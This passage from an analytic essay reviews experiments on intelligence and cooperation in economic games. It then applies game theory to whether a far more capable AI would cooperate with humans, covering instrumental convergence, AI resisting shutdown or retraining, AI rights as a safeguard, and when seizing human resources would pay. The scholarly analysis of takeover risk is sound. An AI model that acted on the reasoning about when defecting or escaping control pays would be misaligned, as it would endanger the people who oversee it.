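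Kanazawa and Fontaine attribute the result to differences in how well people grasp complete anonymity, not in how kind they are. They argue that anonymity is hard to grasp because human brains evolved among people who met repeatedly and could see one another, and that more intelligent people find it easier. To test this, they had some participants choose in front of a video of a young man who seemed to be playing the same game. The video could not affect anyone's anonymity, yet 56% of those who saw it cooperated, compared with 35% of those who faced a blank screen. The effect appeared to be confined to the lower-scoring half of participants, although the difference between the halves was not statistically significant.

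If this explanation is right, some low scorers cooperated because they treated the game as if their reputation were at stake. Others may have misunderstood the rules. Participants studied the written instructions by themselves, and Kanazawa and Fontaine do not report checking whether they understood them.

A Spanish experiment deals with this problem better and has the added advantage that the same people played both kinds of game. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, gave students at Universitat Jaume I an abstract reasoning test and had them play a dictator game, in which one person divides €10 with an anonymous recipient who has no say. The researchers then sorted 162 students into four groups by whether they were above the median in reasoning and whether they were above it in giving. After answering training questions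 about the prisoner's dilemma, the students played ten one-shot games with changing partners from their own group, and then three repeated games of ten rounds each.

Students with higher reasoning scores cooperated less than others in the one-shot games but more in the first repeated game. In the later repeated games, experience mattered more than either trait, and all groups reached similarly high levels of cooperation. If better reasoners were generally more concerned for others, they would have cooperated more in both kinds of game. The given-ends reading predicts this reversal if many people mainly want to earn money and better reasoners adjust to the rules faster.

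In the one-shot games, students who had given more in the dictator game cooperated more at first, while those with higher reasoning ability cooperated less. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Dreber and colleagues on a repeated game in which players' moves were sometimes carried out incorrectly. In that experiment, people who gave more in a dictator game cooperated more only when cooperation could not be an equilibrium for selfish players. Cooperation is therefore weak evidence of generosity when selfish players also have reason to cooperate.

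The Spanish design has two weaknesses. Everyone played the one-shot games first, so practice may account for part of the change. Each group also played only among its own members, so a few early defections in the high-reasoning groups could have led everyone there to expect more defection.

Both experiments also put a high price on kindness compared with the Warwick game. These are the smallest values of α at which a player would cooperate once with each set of payoffs:

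| Payoffs | Partner sure to cooperate | Partner sure to defect | Either equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Kanazawa and Fontaine | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Someone with an α of 0.3 who thought the partner was equally likely to cooperate or defect would cooperate with the Warwick payoffs and defect with the London and Spanish ones. If ability raised α from 0.1 to 0.3, the London and Spanish experiments would probably not detect it. A small rise in α could not explain why the better reasoners cooperated less, but the difference could arise if the other participants misunderstood the game. These results are therefore good evidence against a large increase in concern for strangers, but weak evidence against a small one.

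These findings also don't show that ability makes people selfish. More than a third of Kanazawa and Fontaine's high scorers cooperated. Unless they too had misunderstood the game, they gave up money for a stranger or for a principle.

### Truck drivers who knew the other player's move

*Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2009) reports the study of truck drivers that Pinker cites. The researchers tested 1,066 trainees at an American trucking company, using Raven's matrices as their main measure of ability. In the game, each of two players had $5. The first mover sent either all of it or nothing, and the second mover could then send back any whole number of dollars up to five. The researchers doubled whatever either player sent. Each trainee chose what to send as first mover, and what to send as second mover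 if the first mover sent $5 or sent nothing.

Trainees at the top of the IQ scale were about 28 percentage points more likely to send the $5 than those at the bottom, after adjustment for traits such as age, schooling and personality. But sending was also a good investment, because second movers who had received the money returned $3.73 on average, which was then doubled to $7.46. Abler trainees were more willing to take a favorable gamble and better at predicting what second movers would return. When Burks and colleagues adjusted for each person's attitude to risk and the return they expected, the difference fell to 21 points and was no longer significant at the 5% level. The remaining difference could reflect goodwill or errors in measuring risk attitudes and expectations.

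The second mover's choice is more revealing, because the second mover does not have to guess what the partner will do and there is no later round. Returning $1 gives the partner $2. A player who weighs only the two payoffs should therefore return everything if α is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below, whatever the first mover did. But trainees with higher scores returned more to people who had sent $5 (a correlation of 0.09) and less to people who had sent nothing (−0.17).

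Both correlations are small, but the positive one counts against the view that able people turn selfish as soon as they have nothing to gain. The results don't fit a general increase in concern for others either, since high scorers gave less to partners who had kept their money. They seem to have followed a rule of repaying kindness, and more closely than other trainees did.

High scorers may have cared more about the rule or made fewer mistakes in applying it. Burks and colleagues argue that mistakes alone would make low scorers' choices more scattered without shifting the average. That would be true if people could err equally in both directions, but here they could only send between $0 and $5. Someone who picks at random within those limits returns $2.50 on average. Suppose that careful people return $4 to a generous partner and $1 to an ungenerous one. If a fifth of a group chose at random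 and the rest were careful, the group's averages would be $3.70 and $1.30, which are closer together. Low scorers could therefore respond less sharply to their partners even if they wanted to repay kindness as much as high scorers did.

### Giving when nobody can respond

In the dictator game, the player does not even have an earlier move by the partner to respond to. The game is a demanding test of concern for others because the giver loses a euro for every euro the partner gains. On the simple calculation used so far, nobody with an α below 1 would give anything. Yet about 80% of the students in Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues' study gave something, and the average gift was €2 out of €10. Many of them were probably following some idea of fairness that a single weight on the other person's payoff does not capture.

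Studies disagree about how ability relates to giving in dictator games. Ben-Ner, Kong and Putterman, in *Share and Share Alike?*, found that a cognitive test score helped explain how much people gave, especially among women. Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015), in *Social Preferences and Cognitive Reflection*, describe that link as negative and the overall evidence as sparse and mixed. They also report a study by Chen and colleagues in which students with higher SAT math scores gave more, while students with higher grades tended to give less. Since these two measures of academic ability were related to giving in opposite ways among the same students, at least one of them probably reflects something other than ability, such as diligence or family background.

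The cognitive reflection test uses questions with a tempting wrong answer, so people score well if they stop to check. In an experiment reported in *Angels and Demons*, Corgnet and colleagues found that students who did well on the test were less likely to insist on equal shares, but also less likely to be spiteful, and called these students mildly altruistic. Such people might do badly on a test of fairness but well on a test of willingness to let someone else get ahead.

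Kanazawa and Fontaine mention a study of Chinese children in which the more intelligent ones were no more altruistic than their classmates in the dictator game. Results were similar among the Spanish students. Of the 78 with high reasoning scores who played the prisoner's dilemma, 32 (41%) had given more than the median, compared with 42 of the 84 with low scores (50%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and under the value-change reading the high scorers should have given more, not less.

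Some psychologists have tested whether deliberation makes people less generous, for instance by rushing them or making them remember a long number while they choose. Rand (2016), in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, combined 67 studies and found 17.3% more cooperation when researchers encouraged intuition over deliberation in games where cooperating did not pay. A later meta-analysis of 82 one-shot experiments, with 29,315 participants, found an increase of only 2.2 percentage points. Without six experiments that had told people to rely on emotion, the increase fell to 1 point and was no longer statistically significant. Another meta-analysis, of 60 experiments on giving, found an average effect close to zero. Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021), in *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, even found less cooperation among people who had to classify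 tones while they played.

This research is about how much a person thinks on one occasion, so it can't show the effects of lifelong differences in ability. But it gives little reason to believe that people are naturally kind until they start calculating, or that a minute's extra thought makes them kinder.

### Donations, votes and cars in Sweden

The best evidence for changed values comes from outside the laboratory. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) linked the intelligence test scores of 1.2 million Swedes to official records of charitable giving, voting and ownership of eco-friendly cars. Almost all were men born between 1951 and 1979 who took the tests at about 18, when they enlisted for compulsory military service. The records of their behavior date from decades later.

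According to Uppsala University's *Intelligence linked to behaviors that benefit society*, people who scored one standard deviation higher were 40% more likely to donate, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to have an eco-friendly car. In Elinder and Erixson's earlier working paper, similar relative increases correspond to about 7, 13 and 2 percentage points. Men in the highest of nine score bands were more than five times as likely to donate as men in the lowest. Among some 3,000 women who had volunteered for enlistment, those with higher scores were also more likely to donate and vote, but not clearly more likely to have an eco-friendly car.

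Like cooperation in a one-shot game, these behaviors bring the person little in return. A donation helps strangers who will probably never meet the donor. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, and turnout in the one in question, for the European Parliament in 2009, was only 45.5%. A cleaner car usually costs its owner more, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

Men with high scores may have had parents who taught them to give and vote, so Elinder and Erixson compared twins. They tested whether the twin with the higher score was more likely to donate than his brother, who grew up in the same home and usually went to the same school. In the working paper, which covers 5,890 pairs, the increase in giving per standard deviation fell from 7.6 to 4.7 percentage points, and the increase in voting fell from 12.9 to 4.8. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial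 behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports that in the published version the difference in car ownership between twins was not statistically significant. The twins' shared background seems to explain about half of the original association, and more than half for voting.

The twin comparison does not remove every difference between brothers. The researchers did not separate identical from fraternal twins, and fraternal twins differ genetically. Twins also go on to have different friends and careers. The researchers adjusted for a psychologist's rating of each man's emotional stability, sociability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility, but they had no measure of empathy. Adjusting for income made little difference, so the high scorers were not giving more simply because they were richer. Education explained part of the link between scores and giving, but most of it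 remained.

In a survey by Elinder and Erixson, 581 men also rated their own altruism from 0 to 10. Men who scored one standard deviation higher on the ability test rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations higher on average. The link is statistically clear but weak, since ability would account for only about 2% of the variation in the ratings. The researchers could not link the survey to the records of giving and voting under their agreement with the respondents, so they could not check whether the men who called themselves altruistic were the ones who donated.

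### Why helpful behavior may not show different values

A person who weighs a helpful act by its results will do it when

α × b ≥ c

where b is the benefit they expect it to bring to others and c is what it costs them, including time and trouble. Able people might help more because their α is higher, because they expect the act to do more good, or because it costs them less. Only a higher α would be a difference in what they value.

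Knowledge affects b. Someone who understands what a charity does, or what the European Parliament decides, has more reason to donate or vote, even if they care no more about others. Ease of acting affects c. The Swedish tax records included a donation only if it was at least 200 kronor (about $20) and the donor had given the charity a personal identity number. They covered 47% of the money given to the approved charities. Elinder and Erixson note that less intelligent people may help as much or more in ways the records do not include, such as volunteering.

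The researchers also list theories in which generosity benefits the giver. Able people may find it easier to replace what they give away, use gifts to advertise their ability, or better foresee the favors that helpful people receive in return. Reputation probably does not fully explain the Swedish results. Neighbors can see a car more easily than a donation in a tax record, yet ability was more closely linked to donating than to having an eco-friendly car. This comparison is rough, because the car could belong to anyone in the household and people buy cars for many reasons.

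Social norms are harder to separate from values. Well-educated people may move in circles where everyone is expected to vote. Some vote to avoid embarrassment, which serves an end they already have, while others have come to think that voting is right. Voting records don't distinguish between the two groups. The survey on altruism avoids some of these problems, but people may judge their own altruism by what they do, so a man who donates mainly because his friends do might still rate himself highly.

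### What the balance supports

The two bodies of evidence are less contradictory than they look. If able people had a slightly higher α, they might donate more often, because a small donation can do a lot of good, and still defect in a game where helping a fellow student is expensive. They may also see little moral reason to cooperate in an experiment, since cooperating mostly moves money from a research budget to another student. Someone could defect for that reason and give the winnings to charity. So the laboratory results do not rule out the impartial concern that Pinker expects reasoning to produce.

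Still, the given-ends reading has the better support in dilemma games. When there is no chance of a later reward, high scorers no longer cooperate more than others, and in two experiments they cooperated less. Outside these games, a modest link between ability and concern for others is plausible, and the Swedish twin data are a good reason to take it seriously. But such a link would show only that able people tend to have somewhat different ends. None of these researchers raised anyone's ability and then checked whether the person's values changed.

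### An experiment that would separate the readings

A better test would use the sequential form of the game, so that expectations about the partner do not matter. Each participant would learn that the first mover had cooperated, then choose between 48 points for each player and 48 + k points for themselves with 12 for the partner. A participant who cooperates gives up k points and the partner gets 36 more, so a player cooperates when α is at least k/36. Repeating the choice with new partners and with k set to 2, 9, 18 and 27 would show roughly whether each person's α was above or below 0.06, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Participants would not learn any results until the end.

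Participants would also make the same choices with a computer program whose points nobody receives. A person who "cooperates" as readily with the program as with a human is probably confused or acting out of habit. This comparison would separate misunderstanding from concern for others more directly than training questions can. The same people would also play the repeated game at δ = 0.75, half of them before the one-shot choices and half after.

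The sample would have to be much larger than Kanazawa and Fontaine's. With 68 people split into two groups, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in cooperation only if it is at least about 34 percentage points. To detect a difference of 10 points, they would need about 400 people in each group, preferably recruited outside selective universities.

If high scorers cooperated more in the repeated game but had the same α as everyone else, the given-ends reading would explain the result. If they also gave up more for human partners, but not for the program, ability would be associated with different ends. The researchers could also add a charity donation. Everyone would read the same facts about what the money would do, give by pressing a single button and know that nobody would find out. This would remove much of the variation in knowledge, effort and concern for reputation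 that might explain the Swedish results.

Testing whether ability had changed those ends would take longer. If habits of cooperation turn into values, α should rise after months of profitable cooperation, and sooner among able people. To test whether reflection improves values, researchers could give randomly chosen participants long training in reasoning, with no moral content, and measure α before and after. The test would be fair only if the training improved reasoning in general, and a rise in α would be stronger evidence if it lasted a year.

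## Partners of unequal ability and agents far above their partners

If able people cooperate because it benefits them, how they treat a partner should depend on how they expect the partner to respond. The Warwick players had little basis for predicting this, because they knew nothing about the person they were playing. Outside the laboratory, people usually have some idea of how able the other person is. Lambrecht and colleagues tested whether this knowledge matters by showing players one another's scores.

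### Playing with a partner whose score is visible

The experiment had 430 participants in Heidelberg and Frankfurt. The researchers warned them that others might see their scores anonymously, then gave them 30 minutes for 36 Raven items. Each person then played 26 repeated games at δ = 0.75, changing partners after each one. The 100 people in six of the sessions played the prisoner's dilemma with the Warwick payoffs. In three of these sessions, a bar on the screen showed each player their own score and, roughly, their partner's. In the other three, that part of the screen was blank.

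Players cooperated less when they could see the scores. The clearest evidence comes from the first round of each repeated game, before the new partner has done anything. Among players who scored higher than their partner, showing the scores cut the odds of cooperating by almost 80%, or about 12.5 percentage points on average. Among players who scored lower than their partner, the estimated effect was also negative, but significant only at the 10% level.

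The effect grew with the gap in scores. The researchers' estimates imply that disclosure cut a higher scorer's odds of cooperating by about 40% when the partner was one point behind and by about 90% when the partner was ten points behind. In the first round of the session, disclosure already had a more negative effect on pairs with widely different scores, so the pattern did not depend on experience of playing with low scorers.

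This hurt the lower scorers. In the first round of each game, they earned about 2.3 points less when scores were visible, while the higher scorers' earnings hardly changed.

Lambrecht and colleagues explain the result by a lack of trust. A higher scorer may doubt that a less able partner understands why cooperation earns more in the long run, and so defect to avoid ending up with 12 points. They also mentioned in a 2021 draft that the higher scorer may expect the partner to cooperate whatever happens, and take advantage of this by defecting to earn 50.

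To see which is more likely, the researchers estimated what share of players followed each of four strategies. These are the estimates for the first half of the session:

| Strategy | Higher scorer, scores hidden | Higher scorer, scores shown | Lower scorer, scores hidden | Lower scorer, scores shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10% | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Always defect | 13% | 14% | 25% | 17% |
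| Grim | 34% | 28% | 25% | 35% |
| Tit for tat | 42% | 56% | 42% | 43% |

Higher scorers mostly switched from unconditional cooperation to tit for tat, which suits someone who is wary but willing to cooperate. Few seem to have switched to always defecting, as they would have if they wanted to exploit their partners. This supports the explanation by trust. But the strategy estimates fit the first-round results poorly. Three of the four strategies open with cooperation, so a fall of 12.5 points in opening cooperation should have shown up as more constant defection. The researchers also inferred trust from players' choices and did not ask them what they expected.

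If the higher scorers did distrust their partners, they distrusted them too much. At δ = 0.75, a selfish player does better by playing grim than by always defecting if at least 16% of partners will reciprocate. About three quarters of the lower scorers followed strategies that open with cooperation, even with scores hidden. According to the 2021 draft, the higher scorers discovered their mistake and went back to cooperating as the session continued. The final version still reports a negative effect over the whole session, so their cooperation may not have recovered completely. There were only three sessions of each kind, so one session of unusually suspicious players could also have strongly influenced the result.

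The earlier follow-up to the Warwick study found that high scorers became stricter when they played with low scorers. In this study, they switched from grim to tit for tat, which is more forgiving. The two results are hard to reconcile, although players in the earlier study had to discover their partners' mistakes for themselves. In both studies, the high scorers' cooperation depended on how they expected their partners to behave.

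### Pressing an advantage

The other 330 participants played one of two versions of the Battle of the Sexes. The low-inequality version was the Warwick game, in which the player who gives way gets 25 points and the other gets 48. In the high-inequality version, the player who gives way gets 12.

When inequality was low, disclosing scores raised higher scorers' odds of choosing their preferred option by 32%, or about 6 percentage points. The researchers also compared each person's choices across partners. When scores were visible, a person's odds of choosing their preferred option were 42% higher with a less able partner than with a more able one. Because this compares the same people with different partners, it rules out the possibility that people who usually score higher are simply pushier.

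The higher scorers gained little from this. Lower scorers gave way somewhat more often, but not reliably enough, and pairs more often failed to coordinate. The lower scorers' odds of getting their preferred outcome fell by about 25%, while the higher scorers' odds of getting theirs did not rise.

With high inequality, higher scorers chose their preferred option slightly less often when scores were visible, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The lower scorers' odds of getting their preferred outcome rose by about 26%, and pairs coordinated about as often as when scores were hidden. Lambrecht and colleagues describe the higher scorers as conceding, which fits the outcomes but slightly overstates the change in their choices.

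The payoffs alone don't explain this restraint. If a selfish player thinks the partner will give way in the current round with probability y, pressing earns 48y on average. Giving way earns 25(1−y) with low inequality and 12(1−y) with high inequality. Pressing is better when y is above 25/73, or about 34%, with low inequality, and above 12/60, or 20%, with high inequality. High inequality makes pressing more attractive for a given y because the player has less to lose if it fails.

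The higher scorers must therefore have expected more resistance, or have cared about something besides their own points. Lambrecht and colleagues prefer the first explanation. Someone who would get only 12 points by giving way has more reason to hold out, and an able partner can foresee this. In a 2022 draft, they also allowed that the higher scorers might have wanted a fairer division. People who dislike inequality would object more to a split of 48 and 12 than to one of 48 and 25, so this explanation fits too.

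The given-ends reading easily explains both versions as able players pressing where they expected the partner to yield and holding back where they expected a fight. The value-change reading can explain the second version but has more trouble with the first, in which higher scorers singled out less able partners for worse treatment. That treatment does not show that the higher scorers cared nothing for these partners, since anyone who values a partner's points even slightly less than their own would prefer the 48 to the 25.

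### When the weaker side cannot hurt the stronger

In all these games, players differed in their intelligence scores but had the same power over each other's earnings. The lowest-scoring student in the room could cut a partner's earnings from 48 points to 25 by defecting, just as the highest-scoring student could, however intelligent the partner was. An agent far more able than its partner might be less vulnerable, because ability can bring other sources of income and better protection against attack.

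The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows what this would change. Suppose that one side earns P′ points a round, instead of 25, once the partner has started to retaliate. The other payoffs stay the same. Against a grim partner, a selfish player on the stronger side cooperates when

48/(1−δ) ≥ 50 + P′δ/(1−δ)

which gives δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P′), or 2/(50−P′). With P′ = 25, this is the 0.08 from the original game. The threshold rises slowly at first and then very fast:

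| Stronger side's payoff under retaliation (P′) | Smallest δ at which it cooperates | Average number of rounds at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 45 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 47 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 47.9 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 48 or more | None | None |

Once P′ reaches 48, the stronger side does at least as well under retaliation as it does by cooperating. It gains 2 points by defecting and never loses them, so it defects however long the relationship will last. A more able player would notice this sooner, so greater ability would lead to less cooperation without any change in anyone's goals.

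More hopefully, the table also shows that at δ = 0.75 the stronger side cooperates as long as retaliation can push its earnings below about 47.3 points a round. A partner who can inflict a loss of even one point a round can therefore sustain cooperation, but only because the Warwick game offers so little for defecting. If mutual cooperation paid 32 points instead of 48, a partner would have to be able to push the stronger side down to 26 or less, which takes almost as much power as the Warwick players had.

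David Hume considered the extreme case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment, whatever we did to them. He thought that compassion would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could hold no property against our wishes. For Hume, people keep rules of justice because the rules are useful to them, and keeping them with creatures who could not resist would not be useful.

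In the table's terms, these are partners who leave P′ at 48 or above. Hume's distinction between justice and humanity also matches the two possible reasons for cooperating. Justice, as he explains it, is cooperation that benefits the cooperator, while humanity is concern for others regardless of what they can do in return.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) bases a theory of morality on mutual advantage. Gauthier argues that self-interested people have reason to accept moral limits on their behavior, because people known to keep such limits benefit from cooperating with others who do the same. He accepts that where one party would gain most by coercing another, the theory gives that party no reason to refrain, and that the theory doesn't protect those who can't contribute to others' advantage.

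Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject Gauthier's account of morality, since it seems obvious that harming helpless people is wrong. But it is hard to fault as a prediction about selfish agents. The dictator game comes close to Hume's case, because the recipient cannot respond. People still give something, but those with higher reasoning scores do not reliably give more.

### Why a much stronger agent might still cooperate

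The AI researcher Mark Waser argued in *Rational Universal Benevolence* (2011) that game theory gives intelligent agents a reason to cooperate whatever their goals. An agent that wants paperclips can get more of them if others supply it with wire than if they fight it. On this view, intelligence would make an agent behave better even if its final goals had nothing to do with anyone's welfare.

Bostrom accepts the general form of this argument. He calls an instrumental goal convergent if it would help agents with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and gives survival and acquiring resources as examples. Cooperation meets the condition about final goals. It less clearly meets the condition about situations, because it helps only when others have something to offer or can do some harm. Bostrom warns that an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible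 may cooperate for a while, but would turn on people as soon as it expected to calculate more digits by destroying them. He adds that it would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove potential threats, which would bring that moment closer.

The disagreement is therefore about how often the situation would favor cooperation. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make the most detailed case that it often would. They start from present law, under which companies own their AI systems and can switch them off or retrain them. A capable AI with goals of its own would have reason to resist, and people would have reason to stop it before it could. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does.

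Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. People and AI systems could then make many small trades, each leaving both sides a little better off. Over time, the expected value of further trade could exceed what either side would gain by attacking. A simple promise of peace would not help, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a breach.

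Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to argue that an AI better than people at everything could still have reason to trade with them. In their example, a lawyer named Alice earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would need an hour and charge $300. Alice still hires Betty, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. An AI might likewise pay people to maintain its computers, even if it could do the work better, because it has more valuable uses for its computing power. As it becomes able to achieve more with that power, it loses more by using it on routine work.

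Fighting also destroys resources. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20% of them and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the original total from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more.

The same calculation applies when one side is much stronger. If war destroys 20% of resources and the stronger side has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 72% from war and the weaker side expects 8%. Peace can still be better for both, but the weaker side can get at most 28%. If victory is certain and war destroys only 1% of resources, the weaker side can get at most 1%. So even with a large gap in power, an agreement can benefit both sides as long as the stronger side would lose something by fighting, but the terms may be very bad for the weaker side.

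### Punishment by others

A weak partner may not have to retaliate alone. When a company breaks a contract with someone, that person can take it to court. Salib and Goldstein point out that rights would give AI systems something to lose. Courts could fine an AI that owned property, or bar it from certain kinds of trade. An AI that already expects its owners to switch it off has little reason to fear further penalties.

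For example, suppose that retaliation by the weaker side leaves the stronger side with 49 points a round. At δ = 0.75, always cooperating is worth 192 points on average, and defecting is worth 50 + 3 × 49, or 197. A fine of more than 5 points for defecting would make cooperation the better choice. If the court detected only half of all defections, the fine would have to exceed 10 points. When the gain from defecting is small, third parties can therefore make up for a partner's weakness with a fairly small fine.

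The gain may be large. Salib and Goldstein worry that an AI could use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needed or feared people. They suggest forbidding AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and basing penalties on how much a violation would help an AI escape control, even if no one has been hurt yet.

These rules work only if someone can enforce them. A court can fine a large company because the state is stronger than the company. If an AI were stronger than the courts and the police combined, they would be in the same position as any other weak partner. Salib and Goldstein accept this and say that the AI's abilities relative to people's are what matter, so they also suggest making people more capable.

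Cooperation could break down even before an AI became that strong. Salib and Goldstein note that their cooperative outcome depends on the game having no fixed end. If both sides foresaw a date after which the AI would gain nothing from trade, people would have a reason to act against it before then, and the AI would have a reason to act first. This resembles backward induction in a game with a known last round. Uncertainty about the date would help sustain cooperation, as it does in experiments where a random computer draw ends the game.

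With trade included, Salib and Goldstein's model becomes a stag hunt, in which peace is best for both sides but each should attack if it expects the other to. Peace therefore also depends on trust, and they admit that it is less secure if the two sides doubt each other's rationality. The German experiment suggests that this is a real problem, since able students became less willing to cooperate after learning only that their partner had done worse on a puzzle test.

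### Replacing a partner or taking what it has

Comparative advantage shows that an agent can do better by trading with a weaker partner than by leaving it alone. But an agent that can replace the partner or take its resources has options besides these two.

Whether the stronger side benefits from replacing its partners depends on which resource it is short of. Salib and Goldstein consider an AI that has plenty of chips but not enough energy. People need energy to live, and by assumption the AI does every job with less energy than they do. Hiring them would waste its scarcest resource, so it would do better to take their energy and let them starve. If chips are scarce and energy is plentiful, people are much safer, because they don't need chips to survive. Salib and Goldstein expect more powerful AI systems to overcome shortages like that of energy, perhaps by building fusion reactors. That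 is possible, but an AI could also respond to a shortage of chips by building more factories and power stations on land that people use.

AI systems may also be able to copy themselves, so they need not be short of time as Alice is. Horses are a discouraging precedent. They could still pull carts after engines became common, but for most jobs their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding and stabling them.

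A stronger agent may gain more by seizing its partner's resources than by trading, even when trade is profitable. Suppose the agent earns 48 points a round by trading and 30 on its own. It can also seize everything the partner has, once, and then carry on alone. If the seizure is worth 100 points, the agent keeps trading only if δ is at least (100−48)/(100−30), or about 0.74. If it is worth 200 points, δ must be at least 0.89. A very patient agent, with δ = 0.99, would gain from a single seizure only if it were worth more than 1,830 points. But this assumes that the benefits of seizure are used up at once. Land, factories or energy would raise the agent's income in every later round, so patience would no longer protect the partner.

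People have faced this choice with weaker groups, and the results are mixed. Salib and Goldstein observe that non-citizens often can't vote and that foreign companies lack some political rights, yet few governments tax either group so heavily that its rights to trade and own property become worthless. This gives their view some support, although a company can punish a government that overtaxes it by leaving. They also cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practicing Judaism. The confiscations badly damaged Portugal's commerce, but the Inquisition kept the assets and used them to find more victims. So whoever can seize a partner's wealth may not be the one who suffers most when trade collapses.

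Some evidence suggests that trade makes conflict less likely. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomized trial in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This comes close to the kind of experiment Pinker could not find in 2011. The trial doesn't show whether the participants came to care more about Palestinians or just realized how much they could lose in a war. It also doesn't show how people behave toward a group that can neither fight back nor offer them anything.

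### Trading with ants

Skeptics of trade between people and advanced AI often say that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who writes about the future of AI, thinks they misunderstand why. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning inside pipes, chasing other insects off crops and mending cracks in places people can't reach. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day. People could not force ants to do this work, because they can only kill ants or take their food.

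Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. People cannot tell ants what they want or what they would give in return, and ants may not have the memory to keep to an agreement. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle would not arise. An AI would not have to share all its concepts with us, since even a very simple agreement can benefit both sides.

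This is a good reply to the idea that a huge difference in ability makes trade impossible. Grace concedes that people may be worse placed than ants in one respect, because ants can do things that people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything that people can. She thinks people might stay useful for some niche tasks for a long time before that happens, and that even an unskilled creature can be worth bargaining with if it can get out of the way.

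Her simplest example is telling ants that we won't kill them if they go somewhere else. Both sides would gain, because people would save the effort of killing them. But the ants would get only permission to live elsewhere, and only for as long as killing them remained more trouble than talking to them. Trade of this kind could continue despite an enormous gap in ability without giving the weaker side much it wants.

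### Cooperation between similar reasoners

Hofstadter's superrationality seems to allow cooperation without retaliation or concern for others. Each player treats their own choice as evidence of what a like-minded partner will do. Suppose a player in the one-shot Warwick game thinks the partner will make the same choice with probability q. By this reasoning, cooperating earns an expected 48q + 12(1−q) points and defecting earns 25q + 50(1−q), so cooperating is better when q is above 38/61, or about 62%.

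Many decision theorists reject this argument because a player's choice cannot cause a separate partner to do anything. They think the player should compare what each choice would cause, and that comparison always favors defection. Ability also does not guarantee agreement. When Hofstadter offered a one-shot prisoner's dilemma to twenty friends and colleagues in 1983, fourteen defected.

Even if the argument is sound, it applies only to players who reason alike. A chess champion learns little about a beginner's next move by choosing their own, and an agent far more able than its partner would be in a similar position. The agent might also be able to predict the partner's choice by studying how people behave, in which case it would learn nothing more from its own choice. It would then be choosing between 48 points and 50, and would choose 50.

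The stronger side also has different options from the weaker one. Two players with the same payoffs face the same problem, so each can reasonably expect the other to solve it the same way. If one player can destroy the other, and the other can only refuse to work, their decisions have less in common. A superintelligent agent might well therefore cooperate with another like itself while treating people as part of its surroundings.

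Bostrom mentions a related possibility in a footnote. An agent that treats its choices as evidence about others' choices might adopt a final goal of helping agents like itself elsewhere in the universe, because this would suggest that they had decided to help it too. He adds that it could get the same result by acting as if it had that goal, without changing its goals. Superrational cooperation is therefore not evidence of better values, and the weaker side has little reason to expect it.

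### What the human result needs in order to carry over

A much more able agent would cooperate for the reason the Warwick high scorers probably did only if it expected the relationship to continue and could not profitably end it whenever it chose. It would also have to lose more than it gained by defecting, whether through the partner's retaliation, a court's penalty or the loss of work it could not replace more cheaply. And it would have to believe that the partner would recognize cooperation and return it.

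In the laboratory, the researchers supply most of these conditions. The payoffs give each player the same power to hurt the other, the computer decides when a game ends, and nobody can replace a partner or take their earnings. The players brought only their beliefs about their partners, and those beliefs were enough to disturb cooperation when players learned that their scores differed. High intelligence doesn't create the other conditions, and an agent that could remove them might have good reason to do so.

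Cooperation that comes from concern for others depends much less on them. At δ = 0.75, the stronger agent from the earlier example, which earns 49 points a round under retaliation, expects to gain 5 points in total by defecting. The weaker side loses 105, because it gets 12 points once and 25 points in each of three later rounds, instead of 48 in all four. If the agent gives each of the partner's points a weight of α, it cooperates when 105α ≥ 5, so an α of about 0.05 is enough. The partner's loss counts in this calculation even if the partner can do nothing about it, so Hume's creatures would be safe with such an agent, at least at these stakes.

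A little concern would not protect them if the stakes rose far enough. If the agent could earn 60 points a round after defecting, α would have to be at least 0.36. At 100 points a round, it would have to be about 1.5, which means caring more about the partner's points than about its own. An agent with a mild concern for people could therefore treat them well while it had little to gain from treating them badly, and stop once it had a lot to gain. To be safe with an agent that powerful, people would need it to care about them very much, or to have a final goal of not harming them that it would not trade for any number of points.

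## AI models playing the same games

Researchers have also had language models play the kinds of games that people play in laboratories. Developers first train these models to predict text, then train them further to follow instructions and behave in certain ways. If ability alone made agents cooperative, more capable models should cooperate more, whoever trained them.

### Similar skill, very different cooperation

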